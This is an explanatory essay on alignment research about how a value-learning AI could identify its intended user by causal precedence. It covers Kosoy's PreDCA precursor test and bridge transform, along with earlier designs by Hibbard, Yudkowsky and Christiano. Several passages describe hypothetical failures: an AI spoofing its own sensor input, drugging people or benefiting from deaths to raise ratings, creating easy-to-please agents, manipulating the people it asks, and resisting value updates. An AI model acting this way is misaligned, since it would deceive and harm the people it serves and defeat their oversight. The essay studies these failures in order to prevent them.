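# Choosing which human an AI should serve by who came causally before it

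## The problem of telling an AI which human to serve

Value learning is a family of AI designs in which the AI gathers evidence about what some human wants and acts on it, rather than pursuing a goal its programmers wrote down. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one such technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the goal behind it. The technique requires someone to have already chosen whose behaviour to study. No one has made that choice for an AI that learns about the world at large. It learns about many people, as well as animals, companies and other machines, so its designers need a rule that singles out one of them.

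Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, pictures the simplest case. An AI starts up in a room with its user, the human whose wishes it ought to serve. The user sits at a terminal and can read everything the AI prints, and a camera lets the AI watch much of what the user does. To this scene add a history. A team of engineers built the AI, using ordinary software such as compilers and also AI coding tools, which wrote part of the program. Everybody on the team knows whom the AI is for. What they need is a rule, in mathematics or code, that leads the AI to the same person. (Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups of users for later.)

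### First a model of the world, then a search inside it

Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that human values are so complex that only a powerful AI could learn them, but a powerful AI that has not yet learned them is dangerous. Hibbard proposes splitting the work between two agents. The first only finds and reports the description of the world that best balances simplicity against fit with its observations. It must observe actions to learn their effects, so many lesser agents, each in conversation with one human, supply those actions. The second agent extracts values from the humans modelled in the finished description and acts on those values. It extracts them by having the model of each person rate that person's recent experience between 0 and 1.

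*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a proposal from a research training programme under John Wentworth, adapts the same plan to neural networks. The designers train a world model, the AI's learned description of how the world works and what it contains, and judge it solely by how well it predicts observations. During training, one program searches the model for agents, another tries to recognise the "operator" (the proposal's word for the user), and a third infers what the operator wants. The designers attach the part that chooses actions only once that inference is good enough. The plan is attractive because the search can use everything in the model, including psychology, neuroscience and the behaviour of other people, to work out what the user would do in situations no camera has recorded.

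A model trained only to predict isn't trained to mark anyone as the user. To predict what a camera in the room will record, a good world model has to represent the person at the terminal, because that person moves in front of the camera. It will probably also represent the engineers, the coding tools and the AI itself, with nothing to show which of these is the user. The 2022 proposal also acknowledges that a more basic step was missing, because nobody could say, even in principle, how to list the computations that a neural network represents as happening in the world. Kosoy's designs rely on a mathematical theory that produces such a list on paper.

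The AI holds many hypotheses about the world, each a complete description with some weight attached. Its camera might show a live room in one hypothesis and play a recording of somebody who left years ago in another. In Kosoy's 2023 design, the AI takes each hypothesis separately, lists the agents in it, identifies the user among them, and infers what that user wants. It then chooses the course of action that does best on average across the hypotheses, judging each outcome by the wishes of the user in that hypothesis. The rule for selecting the user therefore has to work in worlds that the designers never saw, including worlds that don't match reality.

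### Agents, goals and a measure of both

A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history, including histories that never happen. A history is everything an agent has seen and done so far. The user's policy includes how they would answer a question that the AI will never print, which a recording of their behaviour would miss. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more an agent wants that outcome. An agent is a program running in the world that does well at some fairly simple goal. "Program" here includes whatever computation a person's brain carries out.

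Agency comes in degrees. Levine compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, with a chess engine that plans many moves ahead and a human being who picks goals and revises them over decades. A search for agents therefore requires a measure of agency, which in turn relies on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the world as a hypothesis describes it after a change to one thing, with the other mechanisms left as they were. In Levine's example, smoke and fire go together, but switching on a smoke machine need not start a fire. To find agents, one replaces an agent's policy with a different one and sees what the hypothesis then predicts.

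Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a measure of goal-directedness on such swaps, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* adopts it. For a program G and a utility function U,

g(G|U) = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well as G by U).

Suppose G is the program in the room's heating controller, and U is higher the closer the room stays to 21 degrees. Suppose we then replace G with random policies. If 1 in 1,024 of them does at least as well as G, g is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If half do as well, g is 1 bit. If all do, g is zero, and we have no reason to say that the controller pursues a temperature.

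On its own, g is far too easy to score highly on, because for any object one can make up a utility function that gives full marks for doing exactly what that object does and nothing for anything else. Even a doorstop would count as an excellent agent. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued from cases like this that behaviour alone can never reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, and corrects for the problem by subtracting the utility function's complexity. The pair's score becomes g(G|U) − K(U), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. If a temperature goal takes 6 bits to write down, the heating controller's score falls from 10 bits to 4.

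The complexity penalty cancels the doorstop's advantage almost exactly, provided that the random policies come from a distribution that favours simple ones. Suppose G takes 500 bits to describe. A random policy then matches G's behaviour exactly about once in 2 to the power of 500 draws, so the made-up utility function has a g of about 500 bits. But that function has to contain a description of G, so the penalty is also about 500 bits, and subtracting it leaves almost nothing.

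The same calculation can be used to infer what a known agent wants. Each candidate utility function U gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power of g − K(U), so one extra bit of g − K(U) doubles the weight. This gives the method some tolerance for human error. A user who occasionally mistypes could be a slightly clumsy person trying to write a letter, or someone perfectly carrying out a plan to write a letter with exactly those typos. The first interpretation has a slightly lower g, but the second has a much higher K(U). *Finding Goals in the World Model* says the best relative weighting of g and K(U) is probably not one to one, and proposes finding it through experiments on simpler agents. Kosoy's 2023 article reworks the measure but keeps both the reward for success as measured by U and the penalty for contrived interpretations.

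It is an open question how well any of this would recover a real person's wishes. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a bad map, or it may have a good map and a strange goal. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent with known beliefs would at least reveal its utility function up to minor differences, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold. An older objection is that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions at all. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less definite values, and that this assumption can be useful without being exact, just as astronomers can speak of the sun's centre of mass without knowing precisely which particles belong to the sun.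 That seems a fair defence of the simplification, but it doesn't show that the method would find the right values. *Finding Goals in the World Model* treats this as something to test, since the inferred function might be simple and plausible but have a maximum that the person wouldn't endorse.

The more pressing problem for choosing a user is that the measure finds agents but doesn't determine which of them matters. Serving the highest-scoring agent in the world model would be a terrible rule, because people may not even come near the top of the list. According to the 2022 proposal, its search could turn up chess programs, evolution or thermometers, which would have simpler goals than any human and higher scores.

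### Why the obvious pointers fail

Typing in the user's name would not solve the problem, because a name is a string of characters and a world model represents only where that string appears. It might be on a door, in a payroll file, at the bottom of several thousand emails, and perhaps in the records of someone in another city with the same name. The engineers would still need a rule for identifying the person from the string.

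Hibbard's design uses an explicit list of humans, which the designers compile. This works because everyone on the list already communicates with one of the lesser agents from the first stage, so each entry effectively means "whoever is at the other end of this connection". The list therefore depends on physical connections to pick out people, and using a physical connection as a pointer has its own problems.

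Suppose the team attaches sensors to the user's muscles and feeds the signals to the AI. Kosoy asks whether the AI would learn a pointer to the muscles or a pointer to the sensors. Both readings fit the data equally well while the equipment works, but they give different answers if somebody unplugs the sensor and plugs in a signal generator. An AI that had learned to point to the sensor would then infer the user's wishes from the generator, and an AI able to send its own signals down the wire could supply wishes that are easy to satisfy. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes the same problem with an object in place of a person. Somebody holds a glove up to an AI's webcam and presses a button that labels it a positive example. The AI may learn to care about gloves or about images that look like gloves. In the second case, a good monitor showing gloves to the webcam would satisfy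 it as well as real gloves would.

Even an AI that looks past the sensor has to decide where the boundary of the user is. Kosoy suggests that the user's inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, or those at the surface of the cortex alone. It's also unclear whether a person's inner monologue counts as input and output. Each choice gives the AI a somewhat different policy from which to infer the user's wishes.

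A reader of *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggested that, if a tool can find bundles of preferences inside a world model, we could identify the operator's by seeing which bundle becomes active when the AI talks to the operator or watches footage of them. This might work in simple cases, but a conversation with the user also activates the AI's representations of whoever the user is talking about, the author of any text the user pastes in, and itself as the other party. Choosing among these is the original problem with fewer candidates. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* locates the difficulty in the same place: "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part."

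### Three ways to choose wrongly

A selection rule can pick the wrong human in the room, such as the engineer who pressed the start button or a colleague who leans over to use the keyboard. Kosoy also wants the rule to exclude humans who lived in the past. Such a mistake may be hard to notice, since the AI will still behave like one that serves a person.

A rule can also pick an agent that is not human. Kosoy's list of unwanted candidates includes other AIs, descendants of the AI itself, animals and aliens. The team's own software belongs on that list too. Levine accepts that a calculator or compiler has no goal of its own and only serves its operator's, but thinks this stops being a good description once AI agents are involved. The measure g doesn't make this distinction between simple tools and AI agents. Very few random programs turn source code into working machine code, so even a compiler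 might score fairly high, and an AI coding tool that plans, tests and revises its work is an even stronger candidate. An AI that mistook the coding tool for its user would try to bring about whatever the tool's behaviour seems to aim at, which could be something like passing tests.

The rule can also fail to find any user. In Kosoy's 2023 design, the AI discards every hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. This filter is sensible if the rule is sound, but if the rule misses the user in the true hypothesis, the AI discards that hypothesis and plans using the false ones that remain.

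One family of rules tries to avoid all of these errors by relying on the fact that the user comes causally before the AI, which involves no name or sensor. Kosoy's 2022 rule selects agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, and refinements from 2022 and 2023 use the close causal loop between the AI and the person at the terminal to pick the agent nearest to the AI. *Finding Goals in the World Model* cites causal responsibility for the AI as a way to make the operator easier to recognise. This criterion rules out a chess program on a stranger's phone, which had no part in bringing the AI about, but it doesn't rule out the engineers who built the AI or their coding tools.

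## Before 2022: causal origin and dated preferences in earlier designs

The idea that an AI's origin could settle whose wishes it serves is about twenty years older than Kosoy's rule. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it to recover from programmers' mistakes. "Friendly AI" there means an AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits people instead of harming them. Its programmers will make mistakes, perhaps in its goals, and an AI that took its current goals to be correct by definition would have a reason to resist repairs. Under Yudkowsky's remedy, "causal validity semantics", the AI investigates what caused its goals, treats some of those causes as valid and others as errors, and rewrites itself into what the valid causes would have produced on their own.

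### Separating what a programmer meant from what they typed

In the literal sense, an AI's causes include nearly everything that came before it. Yudkowsky starts from the AI's past light cone, which contains every event from which light could have reached it. This includes the Big Bang, the evolution of life, the programmers' keystrokes, and the people who could have interfered with the project but chose not to. He then narrows this to the causes that shaped the AI's content rather than merely allowed it to exist. An AI on Earth wouldn't exist if an asteroid had hit the planet at the wrong time, but the lack of an asteroid doesn't seem to affect which goals the AI has. Funders gave the team the opportunity to build the AI, but the goal system came almost entirely from the programmers, whose decisions came from their personal philosophies.

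A cause counts as an error, or "extraneous", if it disrupts a plan on the way to the planner's intended result. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants to type "friendly" and has typed "f" and "r" when something inserts a "q". It may be worth checking whether "frqendly" is better, but if there is no reason to think so, the AI should delete the "q" and carry on. The AI treats its own code the same way, so a programmer's typo, a bug, a bit flipped by radiation, and a whole design that fails to do what its designer pictured all count as extraneous.

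To apply this, the AI has to distinguish what the programmer intends from what the programmer types. The two usually agree, so Yudkowsky looks for training cases in which they differ. In one example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then a correction, then an explanation that the misspelling came from an erroneous keystroke. To understand this sequence, the AI needs a model in which the programmer intends one sentence, something interferes before the message arrives, and the programmer then compares the message with the intended sentence and corrects it.

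Later lessons go further back along the causal chain. A programmer may type exactly what they intended, but intend it because of a belief that later evidence shows to be false. At first the AI lets later statements override earlier ones, though it should ask before accepting a small remark that would overturn a lot of earlier material. Eventually it should learn that a programmer's ideas are valid because they come from valid thinking, not just because the programmer has them. Yudkowsky thinks philosophical conversation is probably the best way to teach this, with the AI holding its conclusions tentatively.

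Programmers sometimes feel that an action is wrong without being sure why. Yudkowsky's design lets them mark it with an "anchor", which refers to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind when they marked it. That is a physical fact about a particular time, so the AI can investigate it by asking questions but can't change it by altering the programmer's brain afterwards.

This scheme treats coding tools sensibly when applied to the engineers who built the AI in Kosoy's room. A tool that produces the code an engineer requested and wanted passes along the engineer's intention, while a bug it introduces is an extraneous cause. But this works only because the AI already knows whose intentions to use as the standard.

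Yudkowsky doesn't want the outcome to depend on who happened to program the AI, so the programmers aren't the people it ultimately serves, either. He divides each person into three layers: traits that the whole species shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. He wants the AI's final values to rest on the first two layers across all of humanity. He expects selfish preferences to mostly cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones reinforce each other. The AI treats the programmers as evidence about human values in general. This would be a poor way to serve a single user, because much of what distinguishes that user from everyone else is in the personal layer, which Yudkowsky discards.

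It is also unclear how far back the AI should trace its causes. Yudkowsky proposes a "rule of derivative validity": "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Under this rule, an AI that suspected human values were fundamentally wrong would also have to distrust its own judgement, because that judgement came from humans. But the causal chain eventually goes back to lifeless chemistry, which has no purposes to pass on. At some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids. Yudkowsky acknowledges this flaw and relies on the AI's other principles to determine where validity begins. Yudkowsky also accepts that an AI's human origin doesn't prove that it should follow human purposes, so the designers have to build in that deference.

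### Judging the future by people's present values

An AI could also satisfy people by changing them. In 2001, Hibbard suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and use that happiness to reinforce its own behaviour. He later accepted that such an AI might alter humans to make them express more happiness. The two-stage design, which he first proposed in 2012, relies on the order of events to prevent this.

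To balance fit against simplicity, the first agent takes the history h up to a chosen moment and looks for the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × prior(q).

P(h | q), the probability that q assigns to the history, measures fit, and prior(q) measures simplicity. Hibbard proves that this agent will report its model accurately. The history is already over when the agent computes the model, so a false report couldn't raise the score by changing the history. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report.

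The second agent scores possible futures by the ratings of the modelled people, and could take each rating from the person as they would be in that future. Suppose the AI could keep somebody permanently drugged. Today the person rates that future at 0.1 out of 1, but once drugged they would rate it at 1, so an AI that maximised the later rating would drug them. Hibbard's solution, like that of later designs that serve the user's past self, is to fix the date of the judgement. The three-argument utility function is

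u(hₘ, hₓ, h′),

where hₘ is the history from which the AI learned its model, hₓ is the history up to the time at which people judge, and h′ is the history that they judge, running into the future. The function averages their ratings. When choosing actions, the agent sets hₓ equal to hₘ, so people as they are now rate every possible future, and the drugged one scores 0.1.

The agent runs two connected copies of its world model, one simulating the present and one the future, so that present people can judge a future they haven't lived in. A simulated person in the present explores the simulated future by sight and sound, choosing what to look at, and then rates it. Hibbard concedes that this is less accurate than experiencing the future, but expects people as a whole to give catastrophes low ratings. The acting agent supplies the software that displays the future, so the ratings can be no more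 reliable than that display.

Hibbard also limits the list of people by date, to humans who are alive when the second agent starts, with parents or guardians answering for young children. If the list included everyone alive in the future, the AI could raise the average rating by creating people who were easy to please. People who have died by the time of judgement stay on the list with a rating of 0. Suppose three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the third person died, a rating of 0 would lower the average to about 0.57, whereas dropping them from the list would raise it to 0.85, and the AI would gain from the death.

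If the date stayed fixed forever, AI systems would go on serving people's old values after those values had changed, which Hibbard thinks would be a catastrophe. The agent therefore relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. One option is for the list's current members to decide by consensus who counts as human.

These updates let the AI's actions influence its later goals. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values by asking questions could manipulate the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or using leading questions. Hibbard's dating of preferences removes one motive for manipulation, since making people easier to please tomorrow doesn't raise today's ratings. But the AI may still have a motive to stop people's values from changing, because new values would redirect it away from its current goals.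 Hibbard goes on to propose self-modeling agents to avoid conflicts between an agent's current utility function and the definition it is supposed to follow.

### Finding a person through a record of their behaviour

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) instead defines a person by data. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would work out the right values, rather than the values themselves. In Christiano's process, a person can think for a very long time with the help of a powerful computer. The process then outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the process, but it must reason about what the process would output.

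A precise version of this goal needs a mathematical stand-in for the person. In *What is paul-boxing?*, an online discussion about what to call the proposal, the proposer summarizes how to get one. The designers put a human in a box, record what goes in and out, and define the person as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". If simplicity means program length, this model is the shortest program that gives the recorded output for every recorded input. The designers can then define what the person would do in a more favourable environment by giving that program new inputs.

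One objection is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of a person would behave nothing like them. Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes a prediction that contradicts the record. That seems right for damaged copies of the person, but it doesn't rule out something else that fits the record perfectly.

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), published four months before the formalization, describes two things that the rule might select instead of a model of the person. One is a simulation of the whole universe, if the universe is deterministic and has a short description. Suppose a program for this person's brain alone takes a billion bits, but a program for the laws of physics, the starting state and the location of the box takes only a million. The rule then selects the second program,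 which simulates the universe and reads off what comes out of the box. This program matches the record, but it doesn't model the person alone, and there is no obvious way to give it inputs that the real box never received.

The other candidate involves an agent with far more computing power that simulates the whole experiment. This agent could predict what the person will do, alter their surroundings, and control the results without anyone inside the simulation noticing. The shortest program might then contain a simulator that reproduces the record to the end and then supplies its own answers. Different measures of simplicity might solve one or the other of these problems, but no general solution seems readily available.

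Christiano's rule could also go wrong in more ordinary ways. If a colleague took over in the box for an afternoon, the best model of the record would be a model of two people. The team can finish the record before the AI starts, but the person in the definition has a powerful computer and might use it to simulate the AI. The AI's behaviour could then influence the number it is trying to raise, unless the definition keeps the AI out of the person's deliberations.

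Christiano presented the 2012 design as the first precise goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but not as an adequate solution to the control problem. The later summary calls the box mostly superseded and never really necessary. It recommends a looser instruction for the AI to do whatever people want and ask them when the time comes. This is probably less fragile than an exact definition of one mind, but the AI would still have to find the right people in its world model.

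### No test of causal order inside a hypothesis

None of these designs has a test, applicable inside any hypothesis, for whether one agent comes causally before another. Instead, they rely on someone outside the AI to connect it to the right people. Yudkowsky's AI learns about its programmers from what they type to it, Hibbard's designers can write the list of humans themselves, and Christiano's team decides whom to put in the box.

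This arrangement doesn't help in a hypothesis where the terminal plays back a recording of someone who left years ago. Hibbard's date would still be meaningful there, because it only counts steps in the AI's own history, which every hypothesis has to account for. But the entry on Hibbard's list might now lead to the recording. Christiano's rule would accept anything that fitted the data, even if it had no part in creating the AI. Requiring the user to come earlier in time wouldn't be enough either, because most people who lived before the AI had nothing to do with it.

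Yudkowsky's light cone comes closest to a general test, but it relies on the physics of our universe, and a hypothesis may describe a simulated world with no speed of light. The light cone also includes everything that could have affected the AI, whether or not it made any difference. To find out whether an agent made a difference, one has to change what the agent does and see whether the AI still comes to exist. Yudkowsky's physical history isn't enough for this, because it covers only who pressed the keys, not whether someone else "would have" pressed the same ones.

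## 2022: an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing

To ask whether someone could have prevented an AI from existing, one has to be able to describe the world without it. Most formal models of AI can't do this, because they divide everything into an agent and an environment, and their hypotheses predict only what the agent will observe after each of its actions. Kosoy told Filan in *14*, an April 2022 podcast episode, that events before the agent existed, and whatever led to its creation, have no meaning in such a model.

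Kosoy's proposal of the same year, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), is based on a theory without this split. For each hypothesis, the AI finds its precursors, sorts them into kinds and assists the human ones. A precursor is an agent that has some policy under which the AI would never have run. This definition depends on what it means for a program to "run" in a hypothetical world, and on what happens in that world when an agent's policy is changed.

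### A bird's-eye view of the world

The theory is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021 and which is now called Formal Computational Realism. Its hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with the AI as part of it. The AI knows its own source code, so it searches each hypothesized universe for places where that code is running. If the code is running on certain inputs, the AI should expect to observe those inputs, and it can compare them with what it does observe. When it plans, the AI can more or less ignore any universe where its code doesn't run.

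Kosoy made the change mainly to correct how the AI measures simplicity, rather than to choose a user. Theorists usually have an AI give more weight to simpler hypotheses. In an agent-centred model, a hypothesis has to include a translation from physics into camera pixels, which is far more complicated than the laws of physics and distorts what counts as simple. Suppose a towel covers the AI's camera. The rule "when every pixel goes black, a constant of physics changes" adds very little to a hypothesis written in pixels, so the AI would have to take it seriously. In a hypothesis written in terms of particles and fields, the same rule requires a long description of one particular camera, so it gets very little weight. The bird's-eye view removes this error. It also lets a hypothesis describe the AI's past, including the people who could have ended the project.

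### Computations and physical histories

A hypothesis Θ in this theory is a joint belief about the results of computations and the physical history of the universe. Γ is the set of conceivable results for all the computations under consideration. Each member γ gives one result for every program, so 7 × 9 may be 63 in one member and 42 in another. Φ is the set of conceivable physical histories. For example, Θ might allow a history in which a working calculator displays 63 only together with a γ in which 7 × 9 is 63.

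Γ includes false results because the theory determines what a universe computes from what would be different if a result were different. Human choices are results too, so each γ specifies how a given person would respond to any sight or sound.

Θ is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can constrain some matters and leave others open. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has a good hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but none about the odd ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as coin flips, and if that guess is wrong, it may fail to learn the correct pattern even for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set that includes every way the odd bits might go. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected outcome across the set. Leaving a matter open without assigning probabilities is called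 Knightian uncertainty.

An AI that reasons about the universe needs this freedom because it can't hold a complete description of a universe that contains it. Kosoy adds that asking whether a universe is running a program only makes sense if one has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. With single distributions, the theory breaks down, and more or less every program counts as running.

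### The bridge transform

The bridge transform, written Br, takes Θ and adds a third coordinate, α, to the computational results γ and the physical history φ. This coordinate is the set of all lists of results compatible with φ. A program counts as running if every list in α gives the same output for it, because the physical world then determines that output. If the lists differ, the output makes no physical difference that would determine it.

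In a simple example, a world has one lamp and one program P, which outputs 0 or 1. On a "wired" hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when P outputs 1, so the possible pairs are (0, off) and (1, on). On an "unwired" hypothesis, the lamp is on regardless of P's output, so the possible pairs are (0, on) and (1, on). Both hypotheses allow (1, on). To test whether α can contain both outputs at that pair, we change P's output to 0 and leave the lamp on. The unwired hypothesis allows (0, on), so α = {0, 1} stands and P isn't running. The wired hypothesis rules out (0, on), so α has to shrink to {1}, and P is running.

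The exact definition generalises this swap. Br(Θ) contains a distribution ω over triples (γ, α, φ) if ω meets two conditions:

- In every triple to which ω gives any weight, γ belongs to α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, replacing γ with s(γ), discarding the triples in which s(γ) is outside α, and then ignoring α gives a member of Θ.

Discarding triples can bring the total probability below 1, so the theory admits distributions whose totals lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

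Smaller sets also pass. On the unwired hypothesis, α = {1} meets both conditions even though the lamp has nothing to do with P. Kosoy changed the definition in 2025 to address this. Under the 2022 definition, the largest set that passes is the informative choice, so this section uses it as α.

### The precursor test

Write G for the AI's own program. An agent H that exists in Θ is a precursor of G if

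there is a policy σ such that G does not run in Br(Θ | H follows σ).

The vertical bar means that one keeps only the part of Θ in which H's program gives the outputs that σ prescribes.

In an example project with three people, Ana may build G or not, Ben may cut the power or leave it on, and Cy may watch or look away. G runs only if Ana builds it and Ben leaves the power on. It then prints 0 or 1 on a screen that otherwise stays blank. Each person has two options and G has two possible outputs, which makes 16 cases. Θ allows all of them, pairs each with the matching physical history, and assigns them no probabilities. G runs in four of the 16 cases.

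If Ben cuts the power, the screen is blank whether G's output would have been 0 or 1. Both outputs are compatible with a blank screen, so α contains both and G isn't running. If Ana builds and Ben leaves the power on, the screen shows a digit. Only that output is compatible with what the screen shows, so G is running.

| Policy imposed | Cases left out of 16 | Cases in which G runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
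| Ana does not build | 8 | 0 | Ana is a precursor |
| Ben cuts the power | 8 | 0 | Ben is a precursor |
| Cy watches | 8 | 2 | Cy has not prevented G |
| Cy looks away | 8 | 2 | Cy is not a precursor |

Ana and Ben pass because each has an option that leaves no case with G in it. Cy fails because neither of Cy's options does. It doesn't matter how likely Ben was to cut the power, or whether Ben ever considered it. Outside a toy example, H gets credit for every opportunity to stop the project, however unlikely.

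The calculation doesn't involve a clock or the speed of light, so unlike Yudkowsky's light cone, it also works in simulated worlds. Kosoy left some details for later, such as what to do about an H that exists only with some probability. Kosoy also listed "major conceptual holes" in the definition of precursors among the main worries about PreDCA. A small change to the example will expose at least one hole.

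### When the hypothesis already fixes Ana's choice

Let Θ′ be the same hypothesis with one added rule, that Ana builds G. Eight cases remain. Ben still passes, because cutting the power still leaves no case in which G runs. To test Ana, we have to keep only the cases in Θ′ in which she doesn't build G, but there are none. This leaves a "distribution" that gives every case a probability of zero, from which we can conclude both that G runs and that it doesn't. The test therefore gives no usable answer for Ana and fails to identify her, even though she built the AI.

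This surprised a reader of Kosoy's proposal, who pointed out that when H creates G, G's code surely wouldn't run if H followed a policy of not creating it. Kosoy replied that the usual infra-Bayesian counterfactuals make sense only for matters that a hypothesis leaves open. One can probably assume that a hypothesis leaves an agent's own future actions open, but not that it leaves open everyone else's past actions.

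Kosoy first thought that such hypotheses might not matter, because fixing Ana's choice makes them longer. If the rule "Ana builds" takes 10 bits to state, Θ′ starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of Θ, so failing to detect Ana in Θ′ has little effect on what the AI does. But the AI plans for the worst case in each hypothesis, and Θ allows for Ana never building it. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than that, so Θ, the hypothesis that lets the AI detect Ana, would have effectively no influence on which policy it chooses.

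Kosoy thinks that realistic hypotheses may avoid both problems by making Ana's choice depend on how G would behave. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which somebody predicts a person's choice and acts on the prediction before the person chooses. Suppose G would receive two questions and answer each one well or badly, and Ana understands the design well enough to build it only if both answers would be good. The AI now has something to plan for, since a policy of answering well gets it built. The counterfactual in which Ana doesn't build it also has content, because three of the four combinations of answers remain: good then bad, bad then good, and both bad. No machine exists in any of them, so α contains all three. The three combinations don't agree on either answer, so G isn't running, and Ana passes.

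The calculation works, but it is a guess that the AI's most probable hypotheses will look like this. Engineers try to forecast what their systems will do, though usually only roughly, and some would build the system whatever they forecast.

As a fallback, Kosoy proposed changing the counterfactual. A "soft counterfactual" also considers coarser hypotheses, which allow everything the hypothesis under examination allows and more. Θ is a coarser version of Θ′ because it drops the rule about Ana. The procedure mixes Θ′ with all its coarser versions, weighting each by the AI's prior. It then imposes "Ana does not build" on the whole mixture and rescales the remaining probability to total 1. Θ′ contributes nothing to the result, but Θ does, so the result includes a consistent world in which Ana refuses and G never runs.

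This handles the example, but very coarse hypotheses could dominate the mixture. The coarsest allows any computational results alongside any physical history, and it gets a lot of weight because it takes so few bits to state. Under it, no program has any connection with the physical world, so G doesn't run, no matter what Cy does. A careless reading of the test would then pass Cy as well. A workable version probably has to compare H's policies with one another and accept H only if G runs under some of them and not under others.

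### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy also suggested a different definition of causation between programs, which doesn't impose a policy on anyone. Let Q be the programs whose causes we want to find, in this case just G. The procedure applies the bridge transform to Θ as before. It keeps γ from the result and whatever α implies about Q, which amounts to whether G is running and what it outputs. It then treats this information as if it were the physical world and applies the bridge transform again. The second α contains all the computational results compatible with G running as it does. If a program has the same output in every member of this set, that program affects whether G runs.

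In each of the original 16 cases where G is running and prints 1, Ana has built G and Ben has left the power on, but Cy may be watching or looking away. The second α therefore contains two cases, which differ in what Cy does but not in what Ana and Ben do. The definition gives the same answer as the table, except that it also lists G as a cause of itself, which one would have to remove separately. If Q contains all programs instead of G alone, the second application returns the list of running programs, as it should.

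The double transform also handles Θ′, since no step empties the hypothesis. Ana builds in every case in Θ′, so the second α agrees about her choice and the procedure lists her. But if the hypothesis also fixed that Cy watches, the second α would agree about Cy's choice too, and Cy, an irrelevant bystander, would count as a cause of G. In this theory, a hypothesis can't fix the result of a computation unless something in the world settles that result, so the transform treats a choice that is merely fixed the same as a choice that matters. The policy-based test makes the opposite error, missing Ana when a hypothesis fixes her choice. Kosoy called the double transform more elegant but was unsure how to perform the step between the two applications, because there are two natural ways to reduce α to the programs in Q.

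### Why the AI's own creations don't qualify

As with Hibbard's list of people, the AI might create someone easy to please. It could write a program D that is satisfied with everything, and then serve D. Kosoy later added a way of picking the agent closest to the AI, but kept the precursor test because the AI could otherwise create a new agent and make it the nominal user.

D is excluded before the test of whether it could have prevented G. The AI, G, finds the agents in a hypothesis by applying the bridge transform while its own policy is still open. Whether D exists depends on that policy, so D would count as a running program only if the procedure first imposed a policy such as "G writes D", and it never imposes a policy on G. D is therefore not on the list of agents from which precursors are drawn, and nothing G does later can add it.

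The criterion here is whether an agent's existence depends on G's policy, not when the agent appears. A child born after the launch, for reasons unrelated to G, may well be on the list of agents, but fails the test because no policy of the child's could have stopped the launch. If the team started an AI coding agent only because a forecast of G's behaviour looked good, the procedure leaves that agent out as well, because its existence depended on what G's policy would be, even though it ran before G did. The procedure would not exclude the coding agent for this reason if the team would have started it anyway.

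### Running a program and containing its output

Martín Soto, who wrote both a summary and a critique of PreDCA, objected that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about, which is a larger class than the programs the world is running.

Soto's example involves two programs that examine the same axioms. A model-finder looks for a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, which would show that they are consistent. A contradiction-finder tries to derive a contradiction from them. They can't both succeed, and we suppose that one of them is bound to succeed before some deadline. A computer runs only the contradiction-finder and lights a lamp if it succeeds. An AI that knows basic logic will allow just two combinations of outputs: a model and no contradiction, or a contradiction and no model. If the lamp is on, only the second is compatible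 with the physical world. The set α then settles the outputs of both programs, so both count as running, although nobody started the model-finder.

Soto doubted that a small repair would help, because the behaviour comes from the core of the theory. He expected a fix to take a theoretical breakthrough. Kosoy doesn't regard this behaviour as a fault. An uploaded human is a program that carries out the computation of a human brain, and Kosoy thinks any program we know to be functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human.

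Soto then raised a harder case, in which a program simulates a person in a room with a computer. The computer gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the axioms, and the program outputs whether the person screamed. That bit carries the same information as the model-finder's output, yet it would be absurd to conclude that a world running only the model-finder contains a person in pain. Kosoy agreed, but replied that the theory doesn't imply this. Simulating a person involves many more computations than the final bit, namely everything the person does from moment to moment. The model-finder's output doesn't determine those computations, so the bridge transform won't count them as running. Soto accepted the answer.

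The answer seems right for human precursors. A person's policy covers an enormous number of situations, and it's hard to see how a world could determine the person's response in every one without doing something equivalent to running the person. The answer gives less protection against very simple agents, because a controller with one output could end up on the list of running programs through a logical connection alone.

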